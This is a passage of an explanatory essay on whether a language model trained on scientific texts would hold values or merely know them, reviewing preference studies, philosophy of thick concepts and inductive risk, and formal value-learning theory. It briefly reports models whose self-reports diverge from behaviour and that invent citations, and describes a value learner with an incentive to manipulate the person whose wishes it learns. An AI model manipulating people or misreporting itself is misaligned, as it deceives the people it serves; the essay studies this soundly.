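# Can an AI system learn values from scientific texts alone?

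## Facts, values and how a language model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks for a user. Developers usually train one on all kinds of writing, including novels, forum arguments and patents. They could instead use a mostly factual corpus, made up chiefly of papers, textbooks, reference works, data and code, with little fiction, conversation or moral advice. It is an open question whether a system trained on such a corpus would acquire ethical dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in morally relevant ways, or would only learn facts about what people value. Some designs for safer AI depend on the system learning those facts without acquiring the dispositions.

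Suppose a model has read every published paper on pain in animals, and a researcher asks it to design an experiment on wound healing in rats. The model might correctly predict that an ethics committee will reject surgery without anaesthetic, or list the signs of distress at which laboratories normally end a study. These answers could show that it has learned from the papers that people think pain is bad. They would not show that the model itself tends to choose options that reduce pain. To test for that, suppose the researcher never mentions welfare, pain relief costs money and makes one of the measurements less precise, and no committee will see the plan. If the model still includes pain relief in the protocol, and does so again when the animal is an octopus, that would be evidence of such a tendency. The model could have this tendency without feeling anything.

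### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nothing in this procedure rewards good conduct, and the model is trained to predict a sentence on the ethics of vivisection in the same way as one on the boiling point of ethanol. However, a model will predict a methods section better if it has some representation of what reviewers find acceptable.

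Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the whole sequence at a modest scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then continued text prediction on 50 billion tokens of selected documents that were longer and better, a shorter stage called midtraining. This produced base models, which continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant using examples, preferences or rewards. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million sample conversations and then 270,000 pairs of preferred and less preferred answers.

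A base model can write as many kinds of author. Its persona is the character or kind of author it is writing as at a given moment. A prompt that opens like a journal abstract evokes a different persona from one that opens "You are an AI assistant". According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of these personas. A model trained on a mostly factual corpus would have a fairly narrow range to draw on, chiefly researchers, textbook writers and programmers, and it is not obvious which persona it would adopt when a stranger asks for help.

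A model may also act on statements it read in training even though they do not appear in the prompt, which is called out-of-context learning. Tice and colleagues suspect that models pick up tendencies this way from text about AI systems, including technical papers on deceptive AI as well as science fiction. A model trained on a corpus without fiction could therefore still pick up such tendencies from the technical papers.

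### Knowing a value and holding one

A system knows a value if it can correctly represent or predict what people consider good, bad, permitted or forbidden. It holds the value if it is disposed to choose by it in new situations, even when that means giving something up. People can easily know a value without holding it. A historian of duelling, for example, can know which insults required a challenge in 1820 without being inclined to fight anyone. A person can also have an ethical disposition without a stated principle behind it. Whether training on facts produces a disposition is a causal question, which cannot be settled by logic alone and so is not settled by Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which concerns what follows logically from what.

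Some tests separate recognizing prejudice from condemning it. The benchmark in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) consists of 1,003 statements that express prejudice against animals on grounds of species. In one task the model labels each statement as speciesist or not, and in the other as morally wrong or acceptable. According to the summary of the results in *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), models reliably detect such statements but rarely condemn them. Even a model that labels a statement "morally wrong" could be predicting what the questioner would like to hear.

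Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried a different separation in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Four models had to pick which of four actions best expressed a given value in situations taken from Reddit, and they picked correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6 per cent when the same models were prompted to answer as a person who strongly endorses that value. Huang and colleagues read the drop as a gap between knowing and doing. That reading seems generous, because playing a character who holds a value still draws on knowledge of what such a character would do.

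### Four tests of holding

A model's stated answers are the weakest evidence that it holds a value. Choices that stay the same as wording and circumstances change are stronger evidence, and choices that require the model to give something up are stronger still. The most demanding test is whether the model still makes the same choices after further training, rather than merely repeating the same phrases.

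Stated answers are easy to collect, so the largest studies rely on them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 items from the World Values Survey to 106 models, setting each item in 625 different situations, and converted the replies into scores on ten basic human values such as security, benevolence and power. They define a model's values as its "latent and stable preference structure" and conclude that models have values in this sense. The replies "swing" with small changes of wording, but the centre they swing around is hard to correct, which Zhang and colleagues call "rigidity". Most models' scores differ more from those of the nearest national population than any two national populations' scores differ from each other.

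The conclusion is reasonable under that definition. But the definition requires less than actually holding values, since the evidence consists of survey replies and nothing depends on them. Zhang and colleagues note that the scales were designed for people and that their prompts were mostly in English. In the two small models they examined most closely, changing the prompt shifted most of the ten values, which makes "stable" a questionable description. They also found that post-training changed the scores and narrowed their spread compared with the base models. A survey of a finished assistant therefore measures the effects of post-training as well as those of the text it learned from.

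Language models' questionnaire answers mostly do not predict their behaviour. To check whether tests designed for humans were the problem, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things language models actually do, such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers. The models' self-descriptions still barely matched human ratings of their behaviour, with a mean correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only verbosity did somewhat better. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compared 25 models, using scenarios derived directly from the questionnaire statements, and reported similar results. People's answers are also limited predictors of their choices. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between questionnaire values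 and choices in scenarios for their human participants, compared with about 0.3 for models.

Part of this gap comes from the format of the tests. Most earlier tests forced a choice between two options, which may record a preference where the model has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the two rankings matched much better. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, many models declined to choose, which lowered their correlations to zero or below.

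Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made consistency itself the object of study. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes ("You receive a pet parrot" is one) and asked which state of the world each model preferred. To every outcome they then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with some random variation around an average. If outcome x has average utility μx and variance σx², and y likewise, the probability that the model picks x is

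P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that the separate answers hang together as one ranking. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than one per cent of sampled triples formed a circle (x over y, y over z, z over x). The rankings also contained things that the developers had presumably not ordered: GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

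Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that value systems have emerged. They acknowledge that their main method still measures stated preferences, and a model that predicted one persona's opinions very well would also give coherent answers. Their best reply is that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open-ended questions. This test comes closer to measuring what the models would choose, but the situations were hypothetical.

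Models seem less consistent when they have a task to carry out. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, gave ten models booking tools and an enthusiastic customer who never mentions animals. Random choices would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. No model did better, and the lowest scored 19 per cent. The comparison is harsh, since the designers made the harmful option the closest match to the request. The variation between similar cases is more informative. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only one per cent of the time. Avoidance tended to be higher where news, searches and Wikipedia paid more attention to the welfare problem. This is only weak evidence of a link, because the study used thirteen scenarios and had no access to the training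 data. If the pattern holds, a model trained on journals might be careful about the welfare of laboratory mice but indifferent to that of camels used for rides.

Researchers have only recently begun to test models' preferences by making them act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models perform whichever task they picked, and criticised earlier work that had counted imaginary trolley problems as revealed preferences. The models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious work, and all twenty tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement. A preference for short tasks is not a moral value, but it does suggest that a stable disposition can appear in a model without anyone having aimed at it. An ethical disposition learned from a factual corpus would have to appear in the same way.

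The closest thing to the rat experiment is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game in which nine models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually uses two units of fuel. One version of the briefing states that the model's team will be scored on harvest, teamwork and "your morality", but does not mention animals. Under that briefing, five of the six models with reasoning switched on killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. When the references to morality were removed, all six killed more than 84 per cent. In both cases they steered round rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could work the controls.

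The models clearly knew that running over a pig counts against a moral agent. It is doubtful that they held the value, because a few lines of briefing determined whether they acted on it, even though avoiding the pig took so little fuel that no tractor ever ran out. But post-training also teaches obedience, and an assistant may treat a list of scored items as everything its employer wants. The game cannot distinguish between these two explanations. One test also cannot substitute for another. Of the four models that took both this test and the travel test, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in the travel test and last in the farm test.

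Results conflict on whether the effects of training documents persist through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that present concern for animals as an ordinary part of competent institutional work. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on compassionate questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, both scored about 52 per cent. In a related experiment, Seawell and colleagues found that the content of the later training matters a good deal. General helpfulness data cut the score of a similarly trained model from 60.2 to 35.7 per cent, while coding data did not change it significantly (65.2 per cent). Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that effects of pretraining text survived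 an identical course of post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models.

All three teams measured persistence through written or multiple-choice answers, so the strictest test has so far relied on the easiest measure. This measure is also flawed, because a base model trained on journals could score poorly just because it lacks practice in conversation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that training on generic instruction examples alone raised a base model's compassion score from 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent, probably because the model got better at answering questions.

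### Three separate questions

Three separate questions need different evidence: whether scientific text contains information about values, whether a learner can extract it, and whether extracting it changes what the learner does. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Papers on animal pain may contain many human judgements that a model fails to learn, or a model may learn them perfectly but use them only to predict what committees will say. Value learning, a research programme that aims to have a machine infer from evidence what people value and act on the result, requires a yes to all three.

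Direct evidence is thin. No published experiment appears to have trained two otherwise identical models, one on science alone and one on general text, and then measured their values. The models in the surveys, the booking test and the farm game had all been trained on a wide range of text, and nearly all had been through post-training. The other evidence is indirect. The content of scientific writing can show what there is to learn from it, and formal results on inference set limits on what a learner could extract. Philosophers have long argued about whether knowing what is good moves anyone to do it. Some models have been trained on scientific and textbook material, though their makers seldom tested them for values. In controlled experiments, researchers have changed a model's pretraining or fine-tuning data and recorded how it then behaved. Some proposed AI systems also rely for their safety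 on a model learning facts without acquiring aims.

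## The values already present in scientific writing

Even a dry research paper contains value judgements. Scientists use descriptive words that also praise or condemn, decide how much evidence is enough, follow rules about how to treat their subjects and colleagues, and share many of the prejudices of their time. A mostly factual corpus would therefore still contain values. But authors state only some of these judgements openly, and others leave hardly any trace for a model to learn from.

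### Words that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, writes of rats on a low dose of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that "the livers showed no sign of toxicity". The sentence reports what pathologists saw under a microscope and implies that the livers were in good condition. *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings* (Rios, Joshi and Shin, 2020) mentions differences between men and women in "substance abuse". The word "abuse" means both that people took a drug and that something was wrong with how they took it.

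Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts that combine description and evaluation "thick". "Selfish" is thick because it criticizes an act for putting oneself first, whereas thin concepts such as "wrong" evaluate while describing almost nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, Williams thought that thick concepts are "guided by the world", since the facts determine whether they apply, and also "action-guiding", since they often give someone a reason to act. Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), used them to argue against the idea that statements divide cleanly into facts and values. A historian who attributes a rebellion to a king's cruelty, for example, both describes the king and condemns him. If Putnam was right, removing the values from a corpus of history, medicine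 or psychology would also remove many of the facts.

Other philosophers would split a thick word into a neutral description and an attitude towards the thing described. The dispute goes back to Philippa Foot, who argued in 1958 that anyone who agrees that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also agree that it is rude. A condemnation would then follow from a plain fact. R. M. Hare replied by trying the same inference with words that many people reject. Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without condemning it as lewd, so the judgement does not seem to follow from the fact alone. Foot's defenders can reply that a word may still apply when someone declines to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever one calls it. Simon Blackburn concluded that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words, which carry a judgement because of the way people use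 them.

"Toxic" fits Blackburn's view quite well. A toxicologist can define it by dose and cell death, and an oncologist wants a drug that is toxic to tumours. "Abuse" is harder to split, because the dose alone does not determine which use counts as abuse. John McDowell generalised this difficulty, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls his reasoning the disentangling argument. According to McDowell, a person who did not understand why people disapprove might be unable to tell which new cases the word covers.

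The corpus would contain information about values whichever side is right. If McDowell is right, a model can apply "abuse" correctly to unfamiliar cases only if it has learned what people disapprove of. If Hare is right, the disapproval is separate from the description, but a model could still learn it from the surrounding text, since papers on drug abuse discuss how to prevent it and rarely how to encourage it. Either way, the model would come to know a value, but the argument about thick concepts does not settle whether the model would also hold that value.

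### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make an ethical judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. In a paper, this decision usually appears as a phrase such as "significant at the 5 per cent level", which means that if there were no real effect, a difference this large would occur at most one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a statement from a statistics textbook that the usual levels are based on practice and have no rigid theoretical justification.

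Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A simple calculation shows how the costs of error change a verdict. Let p be the probability that a chemical is harmful. Calling it harmful when it is safe is a false positive, which costs F (in needless regulation, say). Calling it safe when it is harmful is a false negative, which costs M (in illness). If correct verdicts cost nothing, calling the chemical safe has the lower expected cost when

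p × M < (1 − p) × F, that is, when p < F / (F + M).

If F is £10 million and M is £90 million, assessors should call the chemical safe as long as p is below 10 per cent. If M is £990 million, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. On the same evidence, a chemical with a 5 per cent probability of being harmful would therefore pass if the illness would cost £90 million but fail at £990 million.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not make this choice. They can report the 5 per cent and leave regulators to weigh the costs. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that reporting a probability of 5 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. His answer is not very convincing, since a person can be 5 per cent confident of something without first accepting a further claim about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value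 judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also concede that some versions of the argument fail, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Douglas gives Jeffrey a better reply, arguing that scientists take similar risks before they have any probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times. Among the 50 rats on the middle dose, they counted 20 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry had requested, used a new classification that may explain part of the fall, but its seven pathologists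 still disagreed and had to settle the matter by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as harmless rather than cancerous makes dioxin look safer. If choices like these moved p from 5 to 12 per cent in the example above, the chemical would fail even when the illness would cost only £90 million. A regulator who saw only the final probability would not know that it depended on such a choice.

Douglas's argument concerns how scientists ought to reason. It does not show that these pathologists considered the consequences of error, and she notes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from their software. Papers would therefore give a model many examples of "p < 0.05", but seldom the consequences that might justify it. The model could not easily infer how researchers weighed those consequences, either. If assessors followed the formula and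 called a chemical safe at a probability of 5 per cent, this would imply that they considered a false negative less than nineteen times as bad as a false positive, but they may not have used the formula at all. Writing on regulation tends to be more explicit. Douglas mentions, for instance, that the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer from chemicals that damage DNA was one in a million in the United States. A model could learn that figure as a fact about regulation, although the figure reflects a judgement about how much safety is worth.

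### The norms of research

The norms of research are easier to find in the text. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four, under which scientists should share their findings, judge claims without regard to who made them, put the pursuit of knowledge before personal gain, and expose every claim to organised scepticism. Authors rarely state these norms in a paper, but they follow them when they release data, cite their rivals, declare conflicts of interest or list the weaknesses of their study.

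Research ethics appears more openly, in standard statements about consent, animal care and committee approval. For example, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* that their institute exempted their work from ethical review because it used public abstracts and involved no human subjects beyond a survey of doctoral researchers. These statements reflect moral values in the ordinary sense. As Douglas points out, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, whether or not it makes the results less accurate. But the statements are formulaic and seldom give the reason for the rule. Papers also rarely describe experiments that researchers abandoned on ethical grounds, since these produce no results to publish. A model could therefore learn to include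 the right ethics statement in a manuscript without learning to change an unethical experiment.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) counted the values expressed in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted by hand every property that a sentence presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89 per cent, building on past work in 88 per cent, quantitative evidence in 85 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. The annotators looked specifically for ethical principles but found no mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight of the papers did not mention any need in society, and 98 did not mention possible harms.

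These counts define a value broadly, as any property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, so speed is a value in an antelope. Most of the counts are therefore about what makes research good rather than about good conduct. Birhane and colleagues argue that performance and efficiency are also political, because researchers define them in ways that favour organisations that are already powerful. Even if that is so, a model would probably not learn a view about power from papers that call a method efficient. The sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, and it ended just before NeurIPS began, in 2020, to ask authors about the broader impact of their work.

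Jiang and colleagues covered far more papers in less depth. They used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in operating systems emphasised efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty. In fields related to AI, seven of the ten values became more frequent over the decade. Authors implied their values more often than they stated them, for instance by writing that they "propose a technique", which suggests it is new. A model could pick up such values from ordinary phrasing, even if no author wrote that novelty is good. Birhane and colleagues had warned, however, that automatic methods are biased towards values that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues also looked only at abstracts, where a statement about consent would seldom appear.

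A model may not follow a norm that is common in its training text. Almost every scientific paper ends with a list of real works, but language models still invent references. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. The paper argues that developers have to deliberately train AI systems for science to meet standards such as traceable reasoning and honest estimates of uncertainty. General-purpose models are trained on much besides science, so these failures are only weak evidence about a model trained on papers alone.

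### The prejudices of a period

Scientific writing also contains attitudes that its authors would not have listed among their values. Rios and colleagues measured gender stereotypes in 26 million titles and abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, published between 1960 and 2020. For each decade they trained word embeddings, which represent every word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Embeddings of this kind are much simpler than current language models, but they are still a useful way to measure a body of text. To compare the links between a word w and two sets of words, A and B, Rios and colleagues computed

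s(w) = Σ cos(w, a) − Σ cos(w, b),

where cos measures how similar two lists are, and the sums run over every word a in A and every word b in B. They averaged s over male words such as "he" and "father", subtracted the average over female words, and divided by the standard deviation across both groups. If A contains words about careers and B words about family, a positive score means that male words are closer to careers, and zero means no difference.

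The score for careers and family was above 1.5 in the 1990s but had fallen almost to zero by the 2010s. Associations of men with science and strength also weakened over the sixty years. The association of men with intelligence and women with appearance, however, was slight until 1989 and then rose sharply. Mathematics was closer to female words than to male ones throughout.

In word embeddings trained on papers from the 2010s, "hysteria" was still strongly associated with women, although doctors had largely stopped making the diagnosis during the twentieth century. Rios and colleagues could not tell whether this came from prejudice or from papers that examined the old diagnosis critically, because word embeddings combine all the uses of a word into one list of numbers. A language model processes whole sentences, so it could in principle learn that doctors once held this prejudice without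 adopting it.

Related studies also found bias in medical text, though not always for the same reason. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* reports that the concept of a person is closer to that of a man than to that of a woman in web text, and that the same pattern appears in biomedical papers and clinical notes. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* reports that models trained on biomedical text capture differences between sexes and ethnic groups in medicine better than general models do. Some of these may be real differences in who falls ill, which a medical model should capture. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) point out in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* that clinical trials included too few women for many years, so models trained on their abstracts may work less well for women, however carefully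 the abstracts are worded.

Older literature contains much cruder prejudice. In *Crania Americana* (1839), the American physician Samuel Morton measured the capacity of human skulls and used the averages to compare races, which he ranked by intellect. A corpus that included digitised books might contain both this work and later refutations of it, but nobody seems to have counted how much there is of each. Selecting text for its factual style would not remove Morton's tables, because they look much like any other anatomical data. Dated vocabulary might also influence a model, since researchers have found that one trained further on outdated bird names can start to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

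### Which values are common and which are rare

The available counts of values in papers come mostly from computer science, where performance and quantitative evidence are common. For other sciences, we have to infer the values from the form of the papers. Nearly all of these papers describe methods, report uncertainty and cite earlier work, so a mostly factual corpus probably contains a great deal about accuracy and care with evidence. It should also contain many examples of research ethics from work involving people or animals, even if most are brief and formulaic.

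Loyalty, mercy and promise-keeping are probably much rarer, though this too is an inference from what papers are about, since nobody seems to have counted. A chemist writing about polymers has no occasion to forgive a debt or stand by a friend in disgrace, whereas characters in novels often do. Some scientists do study such behaviour. Economists, for example, run games in which players can break promises to each other for money, but they usually report how often players did so and under what conditions, without saying that it was wrong. A model could learn from these papers to predict when people break their promises, but the papers would give it few examples of anyone objecting.

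The balance would depend on which factual texts the developers chose. Papers made up most of the corpus for Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, but another developer might add law reports, medical ethics journals and philosophy textbooks. Autonomy did not appear in any of the 100 machine-learning papers, but it is one of the central ideas of medical ethics, where writers argue at length about what doctors owe their patients. A corpus could therefore be almost entirely factual in style and still include a good deal of explicit moral argument.

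## What formal theory says about inferring values from facts

Even without ethics textbooks, a mostly factual corpus would record many human choices, such as which treatments patients picked, which prices buyers refused and which experiments committees turned down. Researchers have studied mathematically whether a learner with all such facts could work out what people value. Most of them were considering machines that watch behaviour, so their results need some adapting before they apply to a model that reads papers.

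### Hume's gap

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take this to mean that purely descriptive premises never logically entail a moral conclusion. If a survey finds that most patients lie to their doctors about how much they drink, it does not follow that they are right to lie, however many patients the survey covers.

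Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, warn designers of AI systems against trying to cross this gap, which they call the "naturalistic fallacy". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, criticise systems that learn values purely by observation for the same mistake. One example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. Another is the Moral Machine, a website that collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Kim and colleagues accept using the answers to summarise opinion, but object to treating the summary as a guide to what cars should do. The site's designers left race out of the scenarios, an ethical decision they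 could not have derived from the answers. Anyone who assembles a mostly factual corpus makes similar decisions, such as whether to include Morton's tables of skulls.

The natural reply is that a machine does not need to derive an "ought". It needs facts about what people value and a premise such as "machines ought to have our values", which *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers as a possible link between those facts and the machine's conduct. Kim and colleagues accept that observation can reveal what people find desirable, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Their objection defeats only a crude version of the premise. A designer could instead tell the machine to do what people would want if they were better informed, or if they had listened to those whom their choices harm. Somebody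 still has to choose that version over the crude one, and observation alone cannot settle that choice. Designers often leave this choice unstated; *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that technical work often ignores the normative side.

Kim and colleagues propose that ethical principles set conditions and observation establishes whether an action meets them. Respect for autonomy, for example, forbids treating patients against their will, and a machine can learn what a patient wants from observation. A scientific corpus could supply much of the observational evidence. It could also contain the principle, in a medical ethics journal, but a model that read it there would have learned only a fact about people, namely that ethicists assert the principle.

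Nobody gives a language model a premise of this kind during pretraining, but training might still lead it to act as though it had one. Hume's gap does not rule this out. The formal work is mostly about systems whose designers do supply the premise, and about how much else they have to supply.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described an agent that is uncertain about what it should be trying to achieve. A utility function gives every possible course of events a score. Dewey's agent has a whole pool of these functions, with a probability for each that depends on what has happened so far. Let h be a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and let U be one of the utility functions. Leaving out the part of the history that has already happened, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

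V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ],

where the first sum runs over all histories and the second over all utility functions. The first probability is an ordinary forecast of what will happen if the agent does a. The second, P(U | h), is how much weight the agent would give to U if that history came about.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the agent with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich either at home or at work. Suppose the drone initially gives each wish a probability of 50 per cent and then detects the customer's phone at home. If its designers assumed that people want food where they are, they might have set the probability of this signal at 0.9 for customers who want home delivery and 0.1 for those who want delivery at work. By Bayes' theorem, the drone then becomes 90 per cent confident that it should fly to the house. If the designers instead assumed that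 people order food for the place they are about to go to, they might have swapped the two numbers, and the same signal would make the drone 90 per cent confident that it should fly to the office.

The drone could learn from experience which assumption is better. It might notice, for example, that customers eat the sandwiches it brings to the phone's location and leave the others on the doorstep. But this evidence helps only if the drone already treats eating a sandwich as a sign that the customer wanted it there. An agent can use evidence to correct any particular rule for updating P(U | h), but only by relying on another rule it already has. In Dewey's design, the designers have to supply the first rule. A model trained only to predict papers has no P(U | h) in its design, though it could learn from consumer research that people tend to eat what they ordered.

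The formula also creates a practical danger, because the agent weighs each utility function by the probability it would have at the end of the history. If office deliveries are easier, the drone could raise its expected score by getting the customer to leave the phone at work. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites a proof that algorithms which learn their objectives while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate what they learn.

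### One behaviour, many possible values

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Its methods usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. But people also make systematic errors, so in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without knowing in advance how rational people are.

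The formal model represents a person with three mathematical objects. The reward function R scores how good each action is in each situation. The policy π lists what the person does in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, the model assumes that the learner already knows π perfectly. The learner can then predict everything the person would do, and only has to separate that behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

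Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for every reward R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour π. The behaviour fits equally well if the person is perfectly rational and wants only to perform exactly the actions they do perform, or if they are perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and hate performing those actions. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative.

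A medical example shows what this means for someone reading a paper. Suppose 70 per cent of patients in a study chose treatment A over treatment B. Let d be how much better A is than B by the patients' own values, and let b be how closely their choices follow those values. A common model of choice with random error is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d)).

Setting P(A) to 0.7 gives b × d = 0.85. If b is 1, the patients prefer A by 0.85. If b is 2, they prefer it by 0.42. If b is −1, they prefer B by 0.85 and tend to choose against their own values. The choices could also come from a fixed habit, in which case d could have any value. For example, the form may have listed A first, and 70 per cent of people would have ticked the first box whatever it offered.

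The difference between 0.85 and 0.42 matters when someone compares groups, though it may look like a mere change of units. Suppose only 60 per cent of older patients chose A, but they found the leaflet confusing, so their b was 0.4 while the other patients' was 1. The older patients' preference for A is then about 1.01, which is stronger than the other patients' preference, even though the other patients chose A more often.

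More choices of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity. If the researchers repeated the study with ten treatments at twenty prices, a reader could still reverse the sign of b and of every preference without changing any predicted percentage. People reject the reversed reading because they already have a view about how patients' choices relate to what patients want, and they did not get that view from the percentages. Less extreme mismatches between choices and wants are quite common, as when smokers who want to quit keep buying cigarettes.

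### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work for inferring a person's values from their behaviour. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward that fits with it produces the behaviour, and this takes only a short extra instruction. So the program for a pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, needs a program only slightly longer than that. This pair is therefore among the simplest explanations, although it implies that the person values nothing.

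An explanation that most people would accept must contain more, because it has to state how large each bias is. For example, in experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is therefore more complex than the empty ones. In support, they note that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple procedure for determining it.

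The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Even a small difference in length could matter, because if every additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. But a different programming language might make the reversed pair the shorter one, and the theorems apply only to "reasonable" languages, a term that rests partly on intuition. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting the program's running time, and found that this did not exclude the empty explanations either.

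To choose among the explanations, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, premises about people's rewards or planners that observation does not supply, such as "people choose roughly what is good for them". People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and since their judgements often agree, they must share many of them. Without such assumptions, a learner that acts on its best guess could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the learner does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out. This is a worst case and need not be likely.

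### From watching people to reading about them

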